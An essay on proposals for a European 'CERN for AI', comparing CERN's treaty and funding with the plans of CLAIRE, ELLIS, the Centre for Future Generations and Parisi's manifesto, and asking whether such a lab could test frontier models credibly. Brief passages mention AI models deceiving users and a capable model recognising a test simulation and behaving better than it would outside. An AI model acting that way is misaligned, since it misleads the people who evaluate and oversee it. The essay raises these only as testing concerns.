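# Proposals for a European "CERN for AI" and whether one would give Europe credibility on AI safety

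## What CERN is, and what Europe hopes to copy from it

A "CERN for AI" is a proposed AI research facility that several countries would fund and share, as European states do with CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. European AI researchers put the idea forward in 2018. Think tanks, the president of the European Commission and the governments of seven countries have since taken up versions of it, usually to make Europe less dependent on American technology companies. Some supporters also have other aims. *CERN for AI*, the first of two plans from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, is subtitled "The EU's seat at the table". It argues, among other things, that nobody yet knows how to make the most powerful AI systems reliable, and that Europe should not leave the problem to foreign companies.

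A shared laboratory could well produce good science and cheap computing power without giving anyone a reason to trust Europe's opinion of a dangerous AI model. How likely that is depends on which features of CERN the laboratory would share.

### How twelve states came to share a laboratory

By the late 1940s many of Europe's physicists had left for the United States, which had the best equipment. The most important equipment was the accelerator, which drives particles to very high energies so that physicists can study their collisions. A handful of scientists, including Edoardo Amaldi in Italy and Niels Bohr in Denmark, wanted a joint European laboratory. CERN's *Origins* cites the rising cost of nuclear physics, which states could share, as one of their reasons. CERN's *Where did it all begin?* adds that they wanted to stop the brain drain to America and help unite the continent after the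 war.

The French physicist Louis de Broglie made the first official proposal in December 1949. Six months later the American physicist Isidor Rabi won the backing of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education and science, for regional research laboratories. In February 1952 governments set up a provisional council and gave it 18 months to write a treaty. Twelve states signed the treaty in 1953: Belgium, Denmark, France, West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia (Quigg). It came into force on 29 September 1954, the day France and West Germany ratified it, according to CVCE's *The European Organisation for Nuclear Research*. Nearly five years had passed since de Broglie's proposal, and the foundation stone had not yet been laid.

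American interests probably helped. In an informal history that its own author labels "propaganda", Seifert argues that Washington wanted West Germany in the project and liked the idea of a big European laboratory with no nuclear reactors, because it would keep European physicists busy with accelerators and might slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Much of this is inference, but the founders did choose a branch of nuclear physics not closely tied to the bomb, which made it much easier to promise openness.

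### Who pays, who votes and who does the physics

CERN belongs to its member states, not to the European Union. Each state sends up to two delegates to a council, where it has one vote. The council sets policy, approves research programmes and adopts the budget. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires a simple majority for most decisions, two-thirds of the states voting for the budget, and unanimity to admit a new member. A state that owes more than two years' contributions normally loses its vote.

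Contributions to CERN are based on national income, averaged over three years. For 2026 CERN set them at 1,232 million Swiss francs in total, of which Germany pays 20.4%, the United Kingdom 15.1% and France 13.0%. Estonia pays about 2 million francs and Germany 252 million, but each has one vote in the council. Large contributors have some protection below council level. For example, when the finance committee considered the annual report for 2025, approval required a majority of states that together accounted for at least 51% of contributions.

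Article II of the convention bars CERN from work "for military requirements" and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them available. Under Article VI, staff may not take instructions from any government, and member states may not try to influence them.

CERN now has 25 member states, Slovenia having joined in June 2025. Several, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway and Israel, are outside the EU. According to CERN's *Annual Progress Report 2025* (2026), the organization took in 1,438 million francs in 2025 and spent 1,398 million. The EU supplied about 10 million, less than 1% of the income. CERN's *Annual Progress Report 2025 Appendices* (2026) lists staff equivalent to 2,575 full-time posts, about a third of them on limited-duration contracts, and 12,639 visiting users, roughly five for every staff post. The visitors come to use the machines, and most keep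 their jobs at universities and institutes at home.

Which of these features would an AI laboratory need? The fullest answer comes from Hoos and Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, the confederation of European AI laboratories that began the campaign under the name CLAIRE. They credit CERN's success to six things:

- a treaty between governments;
- independence from industry and from any single government or institution, with public money only;
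- a governing body with one scientific and one political delegate from each country;
- large and stable funding over decades;
- a single physical site;
- a steady flow of scientists who come for a while and then take what they have learned home.

The list is persuasive, but it slightly simplifies the history. Despite the treaty, Yugoslavia withdrew in 1962 and Spain in 1969, both for financial reasons. The convention also allows a director-general to accept gifts, provided that the donor's conditions do not conflict with CERN's purposes. Still, a government that wants to cut CERN's budget has to persuade other governments first, a protection that very few research programmes have.

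### Some terms and institutions

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build them include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all American or American-owned. Frontier testing means examining such a model hands-on for dangerous abilities (such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack), unsafe behaviour (such as deceiving its users) and weak safeguards.

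A body has safety credibility when other governments and AI developers are willing to rely on its judgement of how dangerous a model is. A team can be very good at testing models and still lack credibility if no company delays a release and no government changes a rule because of its findings.

Four institutions come up repeatedly. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and runs common programmes. Its AI Office enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. EuroHPC is the joint undertaking through which the EU and its member states buy and run shared supercomputers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, often before release.

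### One name for four different jobs

People who call for a CERN for AI can mean quite different institutions. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) separates a facility that would lend computing power to any large research project from a "CERN for Frontier AI", which would train models, and a "CERN for AI Safety", which would study how to understand and control them. Testing models that other people have built is a fourth job. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay from 2026, cites a count by the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, of 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used the label for one or another of these aims. (The count appears in a reply that the essay's author drafted with an AI model, so it is best treated as approximate.)

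The jobs overlap in practice, but an organization can do one without doing the others. The French company Mistral, for example, trains its own AI models and sells products based on them, but it has no duty to lend chips to university scientists, publish safety research or examine a rival's model.

EuroHPC supplies computing power. If a start-up trains a model on one of its supercomputers, EuroHPC will know how many hours the training took but not whether the model can help to design a weapon, because checking that is not its job.

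The clearest example of a CERN for safety research is still only a proposal. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an "AI Safety Project", similar to CERN, that would give leading experts a large supply of computing power to work out how to make advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse. The project would get its models through agreements with the companies that develop them, so it would not need to build a frontier model of its own. It would produce methods that others could apply, but would not judge whether a particular model is fit for release.

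The UK AISI shows that an organisation can test frontier models without training competing ones or running a supercomputer service for Europe's start-ups. It also does safety research, which is hard to separate completely from testing because developing tests requires research.

The distinction matters because money for one job, such as building a supercomputer centre, can look like progress on another, such as testing AI systems. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the politically realistic project is a new laboratory that tries to catch up with the leading companies, and that it would probably do little for safety. The essay assumes that AI safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will, not research. The Centre for Future Generations starts from nearly the opposite view, that reliable frontier AI is an unsolved scientific problem that regulation alone will not solve. A laboratory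 could help a great deal if the Centre is right, but if the essay is right, Europe would do better to put its effort into binding limits and inspectors.

### Where the comparison with physics is weak

No company sells particle collisions, so CERN's rivals were other public laboratories, none of which could raise billions from investors on the promise of future sales. A European AI laboratory would compete for staff and chips with some of the richest companies in the world. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, accepted this difference at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, saying in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the European working meeting* that AI needs more capital and needs the private sector "to be fully involved". That is a sensible response to the cost, but it gives up the independence from industry that Hoos and Irgens regard as essential to CERN.

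Their own position has changed too. In 2018 Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek, in *A European Vision for AI*, expected their organisation to differ from CERN by being more distributed, because AI depends less on one experimental machine, and by working much more closely with industry. The later article emphasises a concentrated site and distance from private interests. The change is understandable, because training large models has become so expensive that a big computing centre now resembles an accelerator.

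The sums are also larger. The Centre for Future Generations asked for €35 billion over three years, which averages about eight times CERN's income a year, assuming the euro and the Swiss franc are roughly equal.

CERN can publish its measurements of the Higgs boson because readers can't sell them or do anything dangerous with them. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. The model may be both a valuable product and a useful weapon. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Brundage proposes a worldwide CERN for AI that would start with secure chips and data centres before pooling any work on more capable models. Without that security, Brundage expects thieves to take whatever the partners had just built. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes a similar problem with joint development,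 since the partners would need technology powerful enough to matter and would also have to keep dangerous systems from spreading.

The rules in Article II are therefore hard to copy. CERN's founders could stay out of military work by building accelerators and leaving reactors and bombs to others. AI research can't be divided as cleanly, because a model that is good at finding software flaws is useful both to people who repair them and to people who exploit them. The Centre for Future Generations recommends openness "where responsible" and security "where necessary", which is reasonable, but somebody would still have to decide case by case. A testing body would be even further from CERN's practice of openness, because what it studies is usually another organisation's trade secret.

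### The proposals in order

Much of the recent activity goes back to one sentence in von der Leyen's *Europe's Choice* (2024). As a candidate for a second term in July 2024, she promised a European AI Research Council that would pool Europe's resources in a way "similar to the approach taken with CERN". She gave no budget, site or date for the council, although the same page set a 100-day deadline for opening supercomputers to AI start-ups. Several groups have since offered their own interpretations of the promise.

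- **June 2018:** Six hundred AI researchers present the CLAIRE plan for a network of laboratories with a central hub. More than 2,100 experts back it within ninety days, by the count of CLAIRE (2023).
- **June 2023:** CLAIRE renews its call for public investment, and notes that the British prime minister has discussed a "CERN for AI" with the American president.
- **April 2024:** The Commission's scientific advisers recommend a distributed institute for AI in science, advice they recalled in July in a statement carried by European Interest.
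- **July 2024:** Von der Leyen promises the European AI Research Council.
- **September 2024:** The Centre for Future Generations (2024) publishes its first plan, for one large laboratory devoted to trustworthy AI.
- **2025:** Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, follow it with a blueprint for the institution.
- **February 2025:** Von der Leyen links her "CERN of AI" to AI gigafactories, very large computing centres with partly public funding.
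- **April 2025:** The Commission announces RAISE, a programme for AI in science, as the route to the promised research council. The Centre for Future Generations calls it promising if the Commission designs it properly.
- **December 2026:** Seven countries and the Commission launch the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory with more than €1 billion to start, as announced in Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026).

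## The researchers' plan: a central hub and a network of laboratories

Hoos and colleagues published a three-part plan in 2018. Laboratories across Europe would form a network, agree on the most important research questions and share out the work. Some of them would become centres of excellence and lead the network in their own regions. The CLAIRE Hub, the only part that needed a new building, would be at the centre of the network and have equipment that few universities could afford alone.

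In a short summary of the plan, CLAIRE promised the hub a "Google-scale" computing centre but did not specify how many chips it would have. The hub would also have robotics laboratories, a store of datasets open to researchers throughout Europe, and sites for testing self-driving vehicles, farm technology and automated experiments. Its staff would include programmers, interface specialists and hardware technicians, but no permanent scientists. Researchers would visit for a limited period, perhaps on sabbatical.

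CLAIRE argued that a permanent institute would hire the best people away from the laboratories it was supposed to help, whereas visitors would take home what they had learned. The hub would be a larger version of Dagstuhl, a German centre where computer scientists meet for seminars that usually last less than a week. Scientists at the centres of excellence would hold second appointments so they could spend part of their time at the hub or at another centre.

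Hoos and colleagues deliberately left CLAIRE's financing open in 2018. In their summary, they gave only a scale of about ten times the budget of an EU "flagship" research project, or roughly what CERN gets, for at least ten years. The EU planned its early flagships, such as the Human Brain Project, at about €1 billion each over a decade, so Hoos and colleagues presumably had about €10 billion in mind. They expected the EU, national governments and industry all to contribute.

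Safety had a small place in the plan. Hoos and colleagues listed "value alignment", the problem of making AI systems act on human values, among the topics to study. They also wanted AI scientists to issue a manifesto like the one in which Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned of nuclear war in 1955. The manifesto would set limits on the use of AI, up to and including human-level AI, and define how to measure whether a system complied. This is the closest the 2018 plan comes to testing frontier AI systems, and it doesn't assign that work to the hub.

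### From CERN's budget to €100 billion

By June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, CLAIRE had lost patience with the EU. Its paper *AI made in Europe* blames Europe's weakness in AI on many modest investments and the mistaken belief that coordinating them would produce large effects. CLAIRE, itself a network, wanted to keep the existing networks and fund them for longer. It also wanted individual grants for AI researchers and, above all, a central hub with publicly owned and operated computing infrastructure, but it didn't say how much money this would require.

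The statement compares AI with the human genome, which a company, Celera, set out to sequence for profit in the 1990s. CLAIRE says governments decided that the genome was too important to leave to one company and launched a public project in response. In fact, the public project began in 1990, eight years before Celera. The comparison is still partly apt, because the public project did keep the genome freely available. But sequencing the genome was a task that could be finished, whereas a public laboratory that catches up with today's best AI model will be behind again within months.

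In *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence* (November 2023), CLAIRE and euRobotics, the European robotics association, asked for about €100 billion of public money between 2024 and 2029. That is about €16.7 billion a year, which they put at 12 times CERN's annual budget and about a tenth of the EU's. Five years earlier, CLAIRE had thought a budget the size of CERN's would be enough.

The goal had also changed. In 2018 CLAIRE wanted European research to be among the best in the world, whereas the moonshot was meant to give Europe's citizens, companies and public bodies trustworthy European alternatives to foreign generative AI by the end of the decade. A hub that lends equipment to visiting scientists can't do that on its own, so CLAIRE and euRobotics added on-site experts to maintain, expand and use the facilities. Other researchers would still visit for fixed periods. The two organisations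 wanted the United Kingdom to pay its share and were willing to admit Canada, Japan and possibly the United States. They didn't break down the €100 billion, so it is hard to say whether the figure was too high or too low.

The goal now included trustworthiness, which meant meeting the EU's seven criteria on human oversight, robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental effects, and accountability. The associations also wanted a goal that anyone could easily check off as complete, but the criteria are principles and don't set thresholds. Somebody would have to decide whether a particular model was robust or transparent enough, and the hub would be judging its own work if it decided this for a model it had built.

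### ELLIS, and what Europe actually built

Some of Europe's machine-learning researchers preferred a different plan, with several linked institutes. TechHQ's *Scientists call for establishment of European AI lab* reported that twenty scientists, from Tübingen, Cambridge and elsewhere, signed an open letter in 2018 calling for a European Lab for Learning and Intelligent Systems, or ELLIS. Early estimates put the cost of each institute at about $100 million, plus $30 million a year. Five would therefore have cost about $2 billion over ten years, a fraction of what CLAIRE's backers seem to have had in mind.

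Hoos and colleagues described the letter as well aligned with their own vision. But they insisted on covering "all of AI", including older approaches based on logic and planning, while the ELLIS scientists concentrated on machine learning, in which a system learns from data. ELLIS's narrower focus looks better in hindsight, because machine learning produced all of today's frontier models.

ELLIS was also easier to fund, because a country or a rich donor can pay for one institute without waiting for anyone else. A central hub needs a single site, and governments that lose the competition to host it have less reason to pay. ELLIS now has institutes in Tübingen and Finland and a foundation in Alicante.

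CLAIRE got its network, which by November 2023 had more than 460 members employing over 24,000 people in 37 countries. The EU was also funding several networks of excellence in AI. Nine governments had expressed support for the CLAIRE vision, though this didn't commit them to any spending. Several other associations later backed the moonshot, according to *Towards a European large scale initiative on artificial intelligence*, an analysis by the Brussels think tank CEPS. But nobody built the hub, which would have required governments to give up some money and control. In *What will the European Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence look like?*, the Italian journalist Tremolada writes that all the attempts so far have lacked a headquarters, a common budget and a single system of governance.

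### When is it really a CERN?

The Commission says it has taken up the idea, and has described the AI gigafactories and its AI-for-science programme as akin to a CERN for AI. Hoos and Irgens argue in an article that the Commission is "playing with words". They see the gigafactories as a series of supercomputers and the science programme as little more than a bundle of calls for grant applications. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) publicised the article in February 2026 and traces it to a CAIRNE report of December 2025.

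The six features for which Hoos and Irgens praise CERN come down to four tests: a treaty, independence from both the Commission and industry, a single site, and decades of purely public money. They are right that the gigafactories and RAISE are not a "CERN for AI". The gigafactories will be in several places and depend partly on private investors, and RAISE links existing institutions. But CLAIRE's own earlier plans would also have failed these tests. The 2018 version did not mention a treaty and relied on industry for part of the funding, and the moonshot proposal was for six years of funding. Hoos and Irgens have become stricter about what counts as a CERN as the Commission has started using the name more loosely.

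A treaty would also take time. CERN's founders needed almost five years to get from the first official proposal to a treaty in force. At that pace, a treaty proposed in February 2026 would take effect around the end of 2030, just as the moonshot's deadline ran out. Hoos and Irgens suggest starting with a coalition of willing EU states and like-minded countries. The project would then not have to wait for all 27 EU members, but it would still have to wait for the parliaments of the countries that join.

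More seriously for safety, the tests measure what kind of organisation a laboratory is, not what it does. CERN passes all four but has no reason to test AI models for dangerous abilities. The UK AISI has no treaty and belongs to a single government, yet it tests frontier models. Independence still matters for credibility, because people can easily dismiss the findings of a testing body that a company controls.

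### The case for spreading the work out

Physicists who study collisions need an accelerator, which can't be divided among 20 universities, but AI researchers can use a distant computer from their own desks. Hoos and colleagues made a similar point in 2018, when they expected their project to rely less on a single experimental facility than CERN does.

*‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (Hogan, 2025) collected reactions from several experts after von der Leyen announced the gigafactories in February 2025. Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's national computing centre for science, thought the EU should make the most of what it has, starting with EuroHPC's supercomputers, "instead of reinventing the wheel". Nebojša Nakićenović, one of the Commission's chief scientific advisers, welcomed the announcement as consistent with the advisers' earlier recommendation of a distributed institute. Matteo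 Cinelli, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, feared that the new centres might be slow, centralised institutions with limited access. Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to the emphasis on size. He said CERN's founders wanted international collaboration on basic science, and did not simply pool money to build bigger and bigger facilities.

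These people were talking about gigafactories, so their remarks don't all apply to a hub for visiting scientists. Koski's does, and it is a good argument against buying a second set of supercomputers for the hub, but a weaker one against putting people in one place. Cinelli listed fragmentation and bureaucracy among the EU's usual traps, and complained that Europe has the expertise but struggles to "connect the dots". A reasonable compromise would leave most of the chips where they are and bring the researchers together in one building.

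### A proposal built around testing

In 2024, Ljubiša Bojić of Serbia's Institute for AI Research and Development and several co-authors published a theoretical framework for a CERN for AI whose main purpose would be to test AI systems and align them with human values. They proposed a simulated society in which language models would play the inhabitants, interact and make their own decisions, while researchers observed and corrected the models' behavior.

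A simulated town could reveal failures that may appear only when many AI systems interact over a long time, before those failures happen in a real town. When Hogan asked about the gigafactories a year later, Bojić welcomed them but said they would also need "robust testing environments", research across several disciplines and attention to ethics.

The plan is a theoretical framework, and it leaves open which companies would supply their models, whether they would do so before release, what counts as a failure, and what happens to a model that fails. A simulated society is also a poor way to test whether a model can help someone break into a power company's network. It is simpler to build a practice network and ask the model to break in.

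Combining testing with alignment creates another problem. If researchers correct a model until it behaves well in the simulation, its good behaviour there is no longer independent evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. A laboratory could avoid this by reserving some environments for testing, but it would need separate teams and would have to keep them apart. A capable model might also recognise that it is in a simulation and behave better than it would outside.

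### The Nobel laureate's call

On 29 August 2026 the Italian news site Bergamonews discussed a proposal for a European CERN for AI from Giorgio Parisi, who shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics. The proposal came without a timetable or financial details, according to *Una proposta innovativa* (2026), a summary of the article on the Italian news aggregator Zazoom. It was almost certainly not new, because Parisi and Pierluigi Contucci of the University of Bologna had already published a detailed version for a meeting in Bologna on 9 October 2025.

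*A Manifesto for the creation of a European Center for AI* (Contucci, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) calls for a non-profit research centre with a small permanent staff, medium-term fellowships and a changing group of visitors. It would have one physical hub and use existing European computers as well as its own. Its first task would be basic research into how AI works and how it might go wrong, including how to design systems that won't cross moral red lines, whether at a user's request or on their own initiative. The centre would publish its models openly unless doing so endangered the public.

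Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell, all among the best-known researchers in AI, signed the manifesto. According to Unibo Magazine, the contributors also included Nuria Oliver, who directs ELLIS's foundation in Alicante. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could escape human control, while LeCun has long played down that danger. They probably agreed on the manifesto partly because it leaves much undecided.

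Contucci and Parisi want a "diversified funding base" to protect the centre's independence, while Hoos and Irgens want only public money, for the same reason. A laboratory with ten funders can risk offending one of them, but a laboratory that takes money from AI companies will have trouble convincing anyone that it judges their models impartially.

The manifesto has only one phrase about testing, a promise of "shared capability and risk evaluation standards" for small and medium-sized teams that develop efficient models for uses such as healthcare, robotics and climate research. Common standards would be useful, but these teams would apply them mainly to European models. Contucci and colleagues do not ask for the power or staff to examine an American company's newest system.

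Parisi and Contucci have kept up the campaign. At a technology conference in June 2026, Contucci argued that Europe needs a lot of basic research because nobody yet knows how and why AI works, as quoted in Zazoom's *Tech Contucci* (2026). In September the University of Perugia held an international conference in Gubbio on European AI research, and Umbria 24's *Un Cern dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) presented Parisi's proposal as leading the debate. By November Parisi was calling for a European group of scientists and for states to take a role in managing AI, according to Zazoom's *Il Nobel Parisi* (2026). The manifesto does not specify who would pay or who would give up some scientific sovereignty, two questions Tremolada raised in response to it.

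### What a hub could test

The "test facilities" in the 2018 plan were for technologies such as self-driving vehicles and farm equipment, but a hub with a lot of computing power could also do useful work on frontier testing. Visitors could invent new tests and try them on models that anyone can download. After a few years, several hundred people would have gone home knowing how to probe a model for dangerous abilities, a skill few people in Europe have. National regulators or the AI Office could hire some of them.

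CERN's visiting researchers can come and go because permanent staff keep the accelerators running. The hub proposed in 2018 would have had permanent staff for its computers but no permanent team to test AI models. Such a team is needed to keep the tests up to date, remember why last year's version gave misleading results, and run the same checks on each new model under the same conditions. Otherwise, a change in the score may reflect a change of examiner rather than a difference between models.

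Hoos and Irgens note that CERN's visitors also include company employees. An AI developer might reasonably refuse to show an unreleased model to a visitor who will soon be working for a competitor. For academic visitors, the problem is funding. CLAIRE wanted to award much of its research money based on track record, which scientists build by making new discoveries. Repeating the same checks on each new model is necessary but leads to few publications.

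The later versions come closer, since either the moonshot's on-site experts or the manifesto's permanent core could include a testing group, although neither plan provides for one. CLAIRE's old objection that permanent posts would take staff from the other laboratories is weak for a team of 50, which would be about 0.2% of the people CLAIRE's members employed in 2023. Finding those 50 people is probably easier than getting frontier models for them to examine, because none of these plans gives a company a reason to provide one.

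## The Centre for Future Generations' plan: one large laboratory for trustworthy AI

The Centre for Future Generations wanted a laboratory with 3,000 employees of its own and enough chips to compete with the leading American companies, whereas CLAIRE's hub would have lent equipment to visiting scientists. The Centre's first report argues for the laboratory and estimates its cost, and the blueprint by Petropoulos and colleagues adds its legal form, management and finances.

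The laboratory would aim to "pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and speed up useful applications. General-purpose AI means models that can do many kinds of task, like those behind ChatGPT. Petropoulos and colleagues chose this focus because general models increasingly match specialised ones at jobs such as translation and medical diagnosis, although nobody can fully explain how they reach their answers.

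### An EU body with members from outside the EU

The Centre asked The Good Lobby, a non-profit organisation, to compare six legal models, including CERN's treaty. The Good Lobby preferred a joint undertaking, a research body that the EU can create under Article 187 of one of its founding treaties. A joint undertaking can take public and private money, sell products, set its own terms of employment and, if its board agrees, share profits among its members. EuroHPC is one, and Petropoulos and colleagues point out that it was running ten months after the Commission proposed it. They rejected a new treaty as too slow, so their laboratory would fail the first of Hoos and Irgens' tests for a real CERN.

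The blueprint recommends the UK, Switzerland and Canada as founding members alongside the EU states and their partners in the European Economic Area. London, Zurich and Toronto are important centres of AI research, and the UK and Canada already have AI safety institutes. Other countries could become partial members, which would pay less, have no vote and see only the less sensitive work. A member that leaked technology or deliberately obstructed the laboratory could lose its vote or, in the worst case, its membership.

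Each country would send one political representative to the governing board, and the Commission might have a seat to break ties. Each country's voting power would depend partly on how much it paid, unlike at CERN. Petropoulos and colleagues chose politicians over scientists. They argue that AI has become a geopolitical matter, and that a board that only looked neutral would invite governments to use their influence behind the scenes.

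The board would appoint an executive director, who would choose the directors of research, infrastructure, security and operations. Governments would decide the laboratory's strategy but would not manage its daily work. Two boards of independent experts would advise them. The Mission Alignment Board would check whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose and publish some of its findings. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on expanding programmes and releasing models, and would audit the laboratory's safety rules.

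### Programme directors on the ARPA model

The research would follow the example of ARPA, which the US defence department founded in 1958 and later renamed DARPA. ARPA has no large laboratories of its own. It hires a programme director for a few years and gives them an ambitious goal and a budget, which they can spend on any university or company that might help. Many programmes fail, but the successes include ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Britain's ARIA and Germany's SPRIND work in a similar way, though Petropoulos and colleagues concede it is too early to judge either by its results.

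At the European laboratory, a prospective programme director would spend three months working out a plan with a panel of outside experts. If the laboratory's leaders approved the plan, the programme would run for five to seven years, with reviews at agreed milestones. The director could award grants and form partnerships without following the usual EU procedures. The laboratory's leaders would need the board's permission to add a layer of management.

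ARPA's method suits problems that teams in different places can work on separately. It is less suited to training a very large model, or to studying one that can break into computer networks, because the staff need to work closely together for years, often in a secure building. Petropoulos and colleagues therefore add a second track of in-house teams. The combination is sensible, and it also helps politically, because the outside programmes would bring research money to countries that didn't get the main site.

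### A budget of €31.5 billion

The Centre for Future Generations budgeted an average of €500,000 a year for each of the laboratory's employees, because the laboratory would compete for staff with companies that offer their best researchers millions in shares. Most of the staff would work at one hub in a well-connected city that already had plenty of AI researchers. The computers would be elsewhere, on one to five campuses with a steady supply of clean power. The Centre opposed spreading them any further because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange data.

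The plan includes 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each of which contains two AI chips. In 2024, EuroHPC's eight supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips in total, most of them older and slower.

| Item | Three years (€ billion) | Average per year (€ billion) | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 13.0 | 4.3 | 41% |
| Buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure | 6.5 | 2.2 | 21% |
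| Connections between chips | 5.0 | 1.7 | 16% |
| Staff | 4.5 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Energy | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Other operations | 1.0 | 0.3 | 3% |
| **Total** | **31.5** | **10.5** | **100%** |

The Centre gives the cost as €30–35 billion, or €10–11.7 billion a year. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for all fields, has a little over €95 billion for seven years, so the laboratory would cost about three-quarters as much per year.

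Recalculating from the Centre's assumptions gives about the same total, but two of the items differ. The connections between chips come to about €5.6 billion and energy to only €0.9 billion, and the two differences nearly cancel out. The staff figure assumes that all 3,000 people work there from the first day, which seems unlikely.

More seriously, the spending wouldn't stop after three years. Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of an AI chip at four years, so the laboratory would soon have to replace its most expensive equipment. The Centre also chose the number of chips to match the leading companies by 2026. A laboratory founded now would need newer chips and probably more of them, so €35 billion is better treated as a minimum.

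### Partners, secrets and profits

The Centre hoped that companies would supply a large part of the money. Data-centre firms could help build the campuses, and drug companies might pay for secure computing. A company could also fund a particular programme in return for some of the rights to the results. Companies could advise the laboratory but would have no vote on the board. The Centre warned that some partners might try to sacrifice trustworthiness for speed, and it expected the laboratory's leaders to stop them.

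The plan has two tiers of security, based on a five-level scale from RAND, an American think tank. Most research would be in the lower tier, at levels 1 and 2, which protect against amateurs and opportunistic professionals. Models with dangerous abilities would be in the upper tier, at levels 3 and 4. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 4 should stop most routine operations by the world's best state hackers. Level 5, which is meant to withstand those hackers' top-priority operations, would be added later if the research became valuable enough.

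That may be too late. The Centre expects attackers at levels 3 and 4 once the laboratory becomes a multi-billion-euro project, yet its immediate priority is to protect model weights only to level 3. If the laboratory built a frontier model, a foreign intelligence service might well make stealing it a top priority.

The laboratory would control the models it built. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest letting anyone download the early ones. The laboratory would license later models that were too risky for that to approved companies, and would run the most dangerous ones itself and sell access to them. The income could pay for more research or go to the members through a system of shares, but the founders would have to negotiate the size of each share.

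### How safety is supposed to give Europe a lead

The Centre doesn't expect Europe to beat American companies at their own game, because they have more chips and years of secret know-how. Instead, the laboratory would run three to ten programmes on promising methods that companies neglect. The Centre for Future Generations gives four examples:

- combining neural networks with explicit logical reasoning, to make them more reliable;
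- building systems with a mathematical proof that they will stay within set limits, an approach on which ARIA is spending £59 million;
- designing "bounded" systems that imitate human reasoning, so that their behaviour is easier to predict;
- mechanistic interpretability, which means tracing the patterns inside a model that produce its behaviour.

If one of these methods worked, the laboratory would use it to build a large model. Hospitals, manufacturers and power companies that hesitate to rely on today's AI might then buy the European version. Petropoulos and colleagues cite a Deloitte survey in which organisations that trusted AI were about a quarter more likely to adopt it. But this may be partly because organisations come to trust AI after using it.

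The blueprint reserves at least 25% of computing and staff spending for basic research into reliability and transparency. A quarter of the chips would be 50,000 superchips, more than each campus would have if the chips were split equally among five. Public AI safety researchers have rarely had anything close to that much computing power. This is the most attractive part of the plan, and it doesn't depend on Europe winning the AI race.

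The Centre's commercial argument is weaker. Reddel and Pataki suggest in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that the laboratory could "swiftly leapfrog industry leaders" because the leading companies put far more effort into capability than safety. But companies may neglect a problem because it is very hard. They could also read the laboratory's published results and apply them with more chips than it has, which would be excellent for safety but not give Europe much of a lead. Companies are also already working on at least one of the four methods. The Centre's own example of interpretability is an experiment in which Anthropic researchers altered a model so that it kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

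### Do AI companies really spend only 2% on safety?

The Centre for Future Generations' submission on RAISE, *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*, argues that safety research is neglected. It says that the AI industry invests about 2% of its research and development budget in safety research, while other industries invest 50–90%. Neither figure measures exactly the share of research and development spending that goes to safety research.

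The source is *We have no Science of safe AI*, a report the Centre published under its former name, the International Center for Future Generations. Its 2% figure comes from *The state of global AI safety research*, an analysis by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a group at Georgetown University in Washington. The figure is a share of published research papers, not of money. It covers universities as well as companies, and excludes companies' unpublished work.

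The 90% does refer to money, but only in the pharmaceutical industry, and it includes clinical trials, which test whether a drug works as well as whether it is safe. According to ProMarket, trials and the failures within them account for most of the roughly $2.6 billion it takes to bring a drug to market. The Centre's source, the essay *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, gives a range of 50–90% for "quality and safety measures", and only for drug development.

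In its 2024 report, the International Center for Future Generations was more careful about other industries than the later submission was. It acknowledged that companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, and estimated that aircraft and car makers spend "up to half" of their budgets on it. In the submission, half became the bottom of the range for "other industries". But the 2024 report was careless in one chart, which compares the 2% of papers with the 90% of drug budgets under the headline that drug companies spend 45 times more on safety than AI companies.

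A fair comparison would count everything an AI company spends on testing, security, misuse filters and model reliability. That share would almost certainly be higher than 2%, although nobody outside the companies knows how much higher.

Other evidence still suggests that safety gets far fewer resources than capability. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a safety team and, according to the Centre, never delivered it. Olson (2026) estimates in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. But *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which used a language model to classify papers at three leading machine-learning conferences, found that safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The Centre is probably right that companies underinvest in safety, but its ratio is not good evidence of how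 much.

### Where the plan could fail

The laboratory would have to put safety first while also making Europe richer. Petropoulos and colleagues want it to improve European competitiveness "from day one" and eventually to advance the state of the art in AI. The first report adds that it must be able to pay for itself if the EU borrows to build it. These economic goals would put its director under much the same pressure as the head of an American company to release a model that was late, expensive and slightly unsafe.

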